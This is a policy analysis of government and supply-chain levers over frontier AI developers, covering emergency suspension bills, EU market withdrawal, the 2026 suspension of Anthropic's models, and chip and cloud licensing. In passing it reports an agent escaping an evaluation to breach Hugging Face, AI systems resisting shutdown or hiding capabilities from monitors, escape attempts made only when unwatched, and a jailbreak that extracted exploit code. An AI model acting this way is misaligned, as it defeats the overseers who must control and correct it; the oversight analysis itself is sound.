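The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order needs a written statement of the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the order also needs a technical assessment that applies them.

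Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0. The developer has until day 10 to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, which leaves only five days to issue a final order. The provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision, so if the developer requests its hearing on day 1, the order lapses by day 38. If the developer never requests a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order after day 10.

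A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. Together, the first two orders could stop a model for 135 days, and renewals could extend that indefinitely. The developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift it once the development or use would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

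At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill's definitions do not explain that phrase. The Secretary also picks the hearing officer. A developer that loses can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but suing does not pause the order. The court must set a schedule within ten days, and it can overturn the order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

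Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days and let the provisional order expire without a court ever examining the evidence. The Secretary would need materially different facts to issue another provisional order against the same activity.

An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly helped to break it, such as a cloud company that kept a suspended model running. It would also apply to modified versions of the model, and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. A developer could not avoid the order by moving the model to a subsidiary, the way New York's taxi fleets limited their liability by splitting into small companies. But the order could not recall copies that strangers had already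 downloaded.

The Secretary might learn of the danger from a verifier. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act on it.

Section 8 would also be the only authority that any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is a response to officials improvising with other powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted. The bill would not prevent an official from issuing a similar order for some other stated reason.

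Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan published an outline of a new version on November 19. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

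The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. The new bill would let stricter state laws survive and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Its full text had not been published as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and press accounts of the outline mention no change to the emergency power. Any bill that has not passed by January 3 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

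### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could act only after a "covered incident", which includes a system resisting an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The term also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

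The department could then order the company to take any action proportionate to the incident, such as cutting off users or shutting the system down. The bill sets no end date for these orders. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Neither step would automatically suspend the order, so a company could wait much longer for relief than under the FRONTIER Act, although it could reach a court sooner.

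The bill's main weakness is that it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill would exempt a model released this year until next year, though the department could change the definitions by rule.

Incidents during structured testing do not count either. In July an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

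The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive. If Congress does not, he will be better placed to try again because he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January.

Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both. The FRONTIER Act would block any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless the law creating that power expressly mentioned section 8, which the Kill Switch Act does not.

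### Market withdrawal and certificates

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce risks if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (one of large-scale harm across the Union). The Act sets no maximum length for a withdrawal. The provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but suing does not suspend it.

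This power mainly concerns the market, and it gives the Commission no clear authority to halt a training run or stop a company from using an unreleased model internally. A provider that failed to comply with the Commission's request could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines took effect on August 2, 2026.

A certificate is useful as a stake only if somebody refuses to deal with a developer that lacks one. Once the relevant duties take effect, Article 44 of the AI Act will allow private certifiers to suspend or withdraw certificates for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones. The certifier must first find that the system no longer meets the legal requirements and give the provider a deadline to correct it. The provider must also be able to appeal. General-purpose models do not need such a certificate.

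Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be close to certifiers, because they would give a signed opinion on whether a developer had responded adequately to their recommendations. But an unfavorable opinion would not take a model off the market. The bill would fine a developer for withholding records or failing to report, though it does not clearly make ignoring a verifier's recommendations an offense. Requiring a favorable opinion would be difficult at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no independent private market for this work exists yet, and proposes that the government do it in the meantime.

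### Whether a developer would obey

Fines alone would not make a large developer obey an emergency order. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion a year, or about $192 million a day (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Both figures have probably risen since, which would make the fines even smaller relative to revenue.

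| Violation | Largest fine per day | Share of $178 million |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without a disclosure statement (FRONTIER Act) | $10,000 | 0.006% |
| Breaking one's own safety framework (FRONTIER Act) | $1 million | 0.6% |
| Lacking the means to shut a system down (Kill Switch Act) | $2 million | 1.1% |
| Defying an emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | $10 million | 5.6% |
| Defying an emergency order (Kill Switch Act) | $20 million | 11.2% |

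A developer would gain less than its full revenue by defying an order, since running the models costs money. Suppose half of revenue is left after those costs, and the order covers everything the company sells. Defiance would then preserve $89 million a day and cost $20 million a day in fines, for a net gain of $69 million a day. The fine would exceed the gain only if the suspended models brought in less than $40 million a day in revenue, or about 22% of the company's total.

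The comparison is worse for an order that stops a training run. A developer that defied a provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act for the full 135 days would pay at most $1.35 billion in civil fines. That would do little to deter a developer that expected a $300 billion advantage from finishing first, as in an earlier example.

The court order that follows a suspension order might make a developer obey. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would have to order compliance once the Attorney General showed that someone had violated an emergency order or was about to. A person who willfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. Managers would have to serve that sentence themselves, whereas their company could reimburse them for a fine. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, but the department could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that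 defied the resulting court order would be in contempt.

Most developers would probably obey an order to take a public service offline, because anyone can check whether it is still running. They could more easily get away with secretly continuing a training run or using a model internally, and the government would need inspectors or a cloud company's cooperation to find out.

The European fine is larger but has a similar weakness. At the same revenue, 3% is $1.95 billion, or 11 days of sales. If a fifth of those sales were in Europe, the developer's European sales would equal the fine in under two months, so the Commission would have to be willing to fine it repeatedly.

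### Danger and broken promises

A power to suspend developers only when their models are dangerous does not make their promises much more believable. An official could suspend a developer that had kept every promise if its model turned out to be dangerous, but would have no grounds to suspend one that had broken a promise about a harmless model. The earlier condition for a believable promise assumed that a developer keeps its stake as long as it obeys, but here it might lose the stake anyway. Let r be the chance of suspension if the developer keeps its promise, s the chance if it breaks it, and L the loss from being suspended. The threat deters only breaches worth less to the developer than (s − r) × L.

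If customers come back after a 45-day suspension order, an upper estimate of L is the revenue lost during the order, about $8 billion. If skipping a promised safety test raised the chance of such an order from 1% to 3%, the expected loss would rise by only about $160 million.

The difference could even be negative. Officials learn about dangers partly from developers' tests. If running a test raised the chance of an order from 1% to 5%, because it might reveal something alarming, skipping it would save the developer an expected $320 million. The FRONTIER Act partly offsets this with audits, verifiers and a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that even mandatory reporting could backfire, because a developer under pressure to reduce its models' escapes from test environments might train them to attempt escape only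 when nobody was watching.

According to the same commentary, the bill's strongest powers apply only where there is a catastrophic risk. The remedies for broken promises are milder. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and if it did not, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million a day and an injunction. The injunction could matter more than the fine, since a court might bar the developer from releasing a model until it had run the test it promised. That would be close to the short suspension described in the previous section as cheaper than revocation. However, the Attorney General would have to win a lawsuit first, and by then the developer might have released the next model.

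Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. A suspension for a proven breach could be one. Article 93 comes closer to providing such measures than either American emergency power does. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission's power to request withdrawal does not expressly require a finding of danger, so it could perhaps use that power against a provider that broke its legal duties, though a court would expect a proportionate response.

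A law that made an operating license a stake would be simple to write. The developer would file its commitments with a regulator and hold its license on condition that it kept them. If the regulator proved a breach, it could suspend the model concerned, for longer if the breach was deliberate or repeated. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

A company that could lose its license for breaking its own framework would write a vague one. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could also change the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, so it might revise an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, which would limit how weak the framework could be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) goes further, proposing federal standards that could never fall below a level already set. But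 as the government writes more of the standard, the license becomes less a guarantee of the developer's own promises and more like ordinary regulation.

### The case against licensing

One objection is that licenses protect large companies from small ones. A company with thousands of employees can afford a compliance department, and it may welcome a rule that its next rival can't afford to follow. Altman's request for licensing attracted this suspicion in 2023. Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small companies, and most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would not apply to a developer that had spent less than $1 billion. Such an exemption protects a start-up while it remains small but not when it tries to compete at the frontier. A less comfortable reply is that barriers to entry help to make a license valuable, so a developer has more to lose if its license is taken away.

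Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. The risk is serious here because there are few frontier developers and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. An agency would also be embarrassed to find that a model it had licensed was dangerous. One remedy is to let several bodies enforce the rules. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue a developer that broke its framework, so a captured federal agency could not protect the developer completely. But the attorneys general could seek only fines and injunctions, and only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order.

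Any government that can close a company, whether through a license or by other means, can also use that power to punish a critic or to influence what the company's models tell people. I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. Section 8 has some protections against such abuse, including written reasons, time limits and notice to Congress within three days. But the Secretary is a political appointee, and the bill does not require publication of provisional orders, which are also the ones that courts can't promptly review.

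Supporters can answer that the government already has cruder powers. The Institute for Law & AI argues in a commentary that it is a serious problem for the government to act under laws never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, and that Congress should fix it. A narrow statute could leave developers safer from political pressure than they are now, but only if it replaced those powers instead of adding a new license on top of them.

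Political use would also weaken the license as a stake. Suppose there were a 50% chance that the government would revoke a license for political reasons, however well the developer behaved. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for breaking a promise would fall from $180 billion to $90 billion, because half the time the developer would lose the license even if it kept its promise. Favoritism would be worse, because a developer that expected its friends in government to overlook any breach would have no reason to fear revocation.

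## What happened when governments suspended AI services

In June 2026 the United States government suspended two AI models using export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. The country had no statute written for suspending an AI model. A large developer lost permission to sell its best product, though officials never accused it of breaking a safety commitment.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

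President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model was covered, the developer could let officials examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

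Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore described the scheme as stopping short of formal licensing. But the disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that section. A later clause preserves their existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

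### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license "until further notice" to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

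Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

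The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Accounts differ on how much warning came first. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person close to the company said the White House had given it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. A senior White House official said in the same article that the administration had first spent hours "begging them" to cooperate.

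The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the new models that evening. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers whose software called the new models automatically might lose service even if all their staff were American.

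So an official can suspend a public AI service within hours, long before a court could award damages. Anthropic also obeyed an order it thought was wrong. This fits the earlier expectation about public services, but is much weaker evidence about an order to stop a training run.

### Why the government acted

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, previously the administration's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter also mentioned the risk that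 military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, an attacker could have gotten this particular help from another model, so suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to prevent it. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may have worried about what else the jailbreak could unlock.

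Other observers disagreed about the motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and some saw the directive as further punishment, which Sacks denied. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme national-security hawks. If Ball could not tell, other developers would have struggled to know what conduct to avoid.

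A senior administration official came close to alleging a broken promise. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the official said that the company had not taken the request to fix problems seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch. Those expectations were not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic met them.

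The administration says Anthropic lost access because it refused a request, while Anthropic attributes the loss to its model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which no developer can yet eliminate. Under either explanation, keeping its published safety commitments would not have protected it. The previous section's r, the chance of suspension for a developer that keeps its promises, was therefore clearly above zero.

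### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The directive had barred them from the company's best models for two weeks, so it could have slowed Anthropic's research as well as its sales.

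The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government obtained a technical change in under three weeks, but the public may have gained little from it if rival models would still do the same work.

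Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In a more detailed account of its commitments, Anthropic said it would give officials early access to the most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard.

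Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. The first condition makes access to the models a stake, but the second weakens the incentive to comply, because the department could reimpose the controls even if Anthropic kept every commitment. The commitments are also loose. A regulator could easily prove that a developer had withheld a model from testers, but would find it harder to prove that the developer had not been proactive enough about detecting risks.

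### What the suspension cost

Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company had just filed confidentially to go public. Kahn suggested that the directive might make investors less enthusiastic. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) thought the risk of another shutdown could be an obstacle to the listing. Neither reported a measured loss of revenue or customers.

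Anthropic lost at most roughly $3.4 billion in sales, or 0.35% of its valuation, which is 19 days of its entire revenue at the late-July rate of about $178 million a day. The real loss was probably far smaller, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

The suspension's lasting effect on the company's value is harder to estimate. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading in November, roughly a third more than its May valuation, so the suspension did not ruin it. But revenue was growing fast and the share sale brought in cash, and nobody can tell from the two valuations whether investors would have paid more without the June suspension.

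Customers may have changed their view of American AI companies in general. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that universities, hospitals and banks learned without warning that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that it showed Europe needed its own AI. Anthropic's American rivals would bear part of any resulting harm, although they had done nothing to cause it.

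These figures also allow a rough guess at how much the new stake could deter. Suppose Anthropic expects a 50% chance of another suspension if it breaks a commitment and a 10% chance if it keeps them all, and that a suspension would cost it the full $3.4 billion. Breaking a commitment would then add 40% of $3.4 billion, or about $1.4 billion, to its expected losses, so the threat would deter only breaches worth less than that. That might be enough to make the company report a jailbreak promptly, but it is far less than the $300 billion advantage that a developer got in an earlier example by skipping a test to finish first. The June directive had no end date, and a suspension like that could cost much more, but Anthropic has now seen the government lift one after less than three weeks.

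### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited launch. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI, Altman and Axios, and argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

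That is plausible, and if true it matters a lot, because it would mean that suspending one developer made another more obedient. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway. It described the limited launch as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and the executive order had just set up a similar procedure for sharing models with trusted partners. Altman also criticized the arrangement as not "quite the process that we think is optimal", and Axios reported that the company had called such government reviews unsustainable.

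Even on the Center's reading, the government got a 12-day delay in a launch that everyone could see. It didn't have to investigate whether OpenAI had complied, as it would if the company might have secretly skipped a safety test.

### The unpublished framework

In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that the executive order had really created involuntary licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a license. The administration finished its voluntary framework around August 1 but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

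TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. National security justifies some of the secrecy, since a published cyber test could help developers train their models to pass it and help attackers find weak points.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies on September 1 to obtain the government's AI testing framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The group argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents,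 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

On October 30, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply. One record is a seven-page framework dated July 31. In another 28, nearly all emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a model. These are dated June 25 to September 17, so the approvals continued after the dispute over Fable 5. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

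The leading developers have presumably read the framework, so it may guide their conduct even though the public can't see it. But customers and investors can't tell whether a suspended developer broke a rule or merely displeased an official. Unwritten understandings also depend on who holds office. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who implemented the executive order, lost his job in November. A developer that had relied on his assurances would have to seek new ones from his successor.

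Many of the critics accept that the government should be able to act. The Center for American Progress concedes that the directive against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued a similar one. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable, but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger it while keeping the tests secret. Export rules for encryption had a published threshold, the key length above which controls applied. She would also let a developer release its model if the review period ended without a decision.

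The Atlantic Council piece proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a model, send that finding to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless they have new evidence. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if doing so can lead to a suspension, the same problem raised by the previous section's example of a skipped test. To address this, it proposes a threshold for review that doesn't depend on what companies volunteer.

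The legal basis for the directive is also open to challenge. A post for the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. If a court decided it does not, the Commerce Department could no longer suspend an online service this way unless Congress passed one of the bills that would create a clearer power.

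### Blocks of ChatGPT and Grok

Other governments have blocked AI services over something closer to a rule violation. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The authority then published conditions, OpenAI met enough of them, and the service returned after about four weeks.

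In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. The company restricted the editing of photographs of real people, and both countries restored access within about three weeks.

| Service and government | Length | Main complaint | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
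| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | About 4 weeks | Unlawful use of personal data, no age checks | Clearer privacy notice, a way to object to use of data in training, an age check |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Under 2 weeks | Sexual images of real people | Limits on editing photographs of real people |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | About 3 weeks | Sexual images of real people | The same limits, plus written commitments |
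| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | 19 days | A jailbreak and possible use by foreign militaries | New classifier, commitments to the government |

The companies changed something each time, but it is harder to say how much of the change the blocks caused. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere were also investigating Grok in January, and xAI might have restricted it even without losing two Southeast Asian markets. Italy provides clearer evidence because the authority publicly told OpenAI what it had to do, and OpenAI did much of it within weeks.

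All these changes cost little compared with what the companies were worth. OpenAI could add a privacy notice and an age check without slowing its research, and Anthropic could train a classifier in two weeks. A company that makes a small change to regain a market would not necessarily give up a lead over its rivals to do so.

The list of suspensions is also poor evidence of whether the threat of suspension deters companies. A government suspends a service only after the conduct it objects to has happened, so the list contains only cases where the threat failed to prevent that conduct or the company never considered it. A developer that ran an extra test because it feared a block would not appear on the list. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare how carefully companies behave where a regulator can suspend them and where it cannot, and AI developers have faced the threat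 for too short a time to allow that comparison.

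## Making access to chips and cloud capacity conditional

A government that orders a developer to stop a training run may struggle to confirm that it has stopped, but the company supplying the computers can see how heavily the developer is using them and can switch them off. Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, and most of it runs on chips from a few manufacturers. Losing access would seriously harm their business, and either a government or a private supplier could hold this stake.

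A holder could withhold compute in three ways. A cloud provider could suspend a developer's account, a government could block the developer from getting more chips, or the chips could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their cryptographic license. Cloud providers already suspend customers, and governments restrict chip exports. Chips that need such a license exist mostly as designs.

### Suspending a cloud account

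The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates suspension by a cloud provider as deployable now, because providers already suspend customers in their ordinary business. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for instance, lets Amazon suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer breaches the agreement, creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. The customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, and most of the terms are confidential.

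Clauses of this kind protect the provider. They allow it to act but do not require it to, and a developer that skipped a promised safety test would not necessarily have breached its cloud contract. The two companies could add a clause covering such a promise, for example by requiring the provider to stop the developer's large training runs within two days of an independent auditor confirming a breach. The provider could not then choose to be lenient, and the developer could sue if the provider acted without the auditor's confirmation.

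The clause would need an auditor because a provider can't see enough on its own. A provider knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for providers to check customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do to detect money laundering. But a provider generally can't tell what a customer's program is doing without looking at the code or data, so it would notice a huge training run without knowing whether the developer had tested the model.

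A developer suspended by a compute provider can no longer use that provider's chips to train models or serve customers. It keeps any capacity it has elsewhere, though, and can choose to give up only its least valuable work. In May 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, rented Anthropic a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the extra capacity allowed Anthropic to raise usage limits on its coding tool. If Anthropic lost that data center, it would not necessarily have to bring back the old limits, because it could cut some of its training instead.

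### Refusing to supply chips

If a government refuses a developer new chips, the developer can still run its current service and do any training that fits on its existing hardware. The loss grows with time. If rivals doubled their capacity every year, a developer that could buy nothing for a year would finish the year with half the capacity of a rival that had started with the same amount.

The United States uses export controls to deny chips to some foreign buyers. These controls work largely because few companies can manufacture advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names three: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. But export controls give the Commerce Department no obvious way to block a sale from Nvidia to an American developer with a data center in Texas. Congress would have to pass a law making domestic sales conditional, for example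 on whether the buyer has kept its published safety commitments.

Recent American measures have a different purpose, to keep advanced chips away from China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access. According to Lau and colleagues, it addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. One was Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

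Some members of Congress also want to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The version introduced in 2025 would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip. Lawmakers were circulating revised language in November, so the details may change. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding some chip restrictions, but Congress had not passed the bill by December 1. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

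The usual way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

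These measures would not reveal or punish a broken safety commitment. A chip's location doesn't show whether its owner has skipped a safety test, and the remote-access rule isn't aimed at American developers who rent chips abroad. The measures could still help indirectly. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect export controls and demand for better protection against model theft to motivate much of the hardware security that chip licenses would need.

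### How a chip license would work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which each license is a cryptographic key that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another license.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives the example of a license, signed with a regulator's private key, for 10^15 clock cycles on one particular chip. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of a recent AI chip, the license would last about a week.

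Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a more secure version. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block controls some simple function that the chip can't work without, such as routing data. A license reaches a block in four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
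2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when none is left.

An owner can't reuse an old license, because the block requires a new number each time. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100 chip.

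The issuer revokes a license by not renewing it, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a remote "off" signal. The chip can keep working until it has used up its current license's allowance. A week's allowance lets a developer do up to a week of training after the issuer has decided to stop it, and an idle chip in Petrie's design keeps its allowance for later. Smaller allowances would stop a developer sooner, but a broken connection to the issuer would then halt legitimate work more often.

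### What a license could permit, and who would issue it

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more flexible device called a flexHEG. It consists of an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor can monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, and it can block work that breaks a rule. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the chip.

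An authority could require an operating license for any use of such a chip, only for very large training runs, or for one specific run. It might issue the license after the developer passed an audit and refuse to renew it if the developer broke a rule. Such a license would work much like the conditional operating license described earlier.

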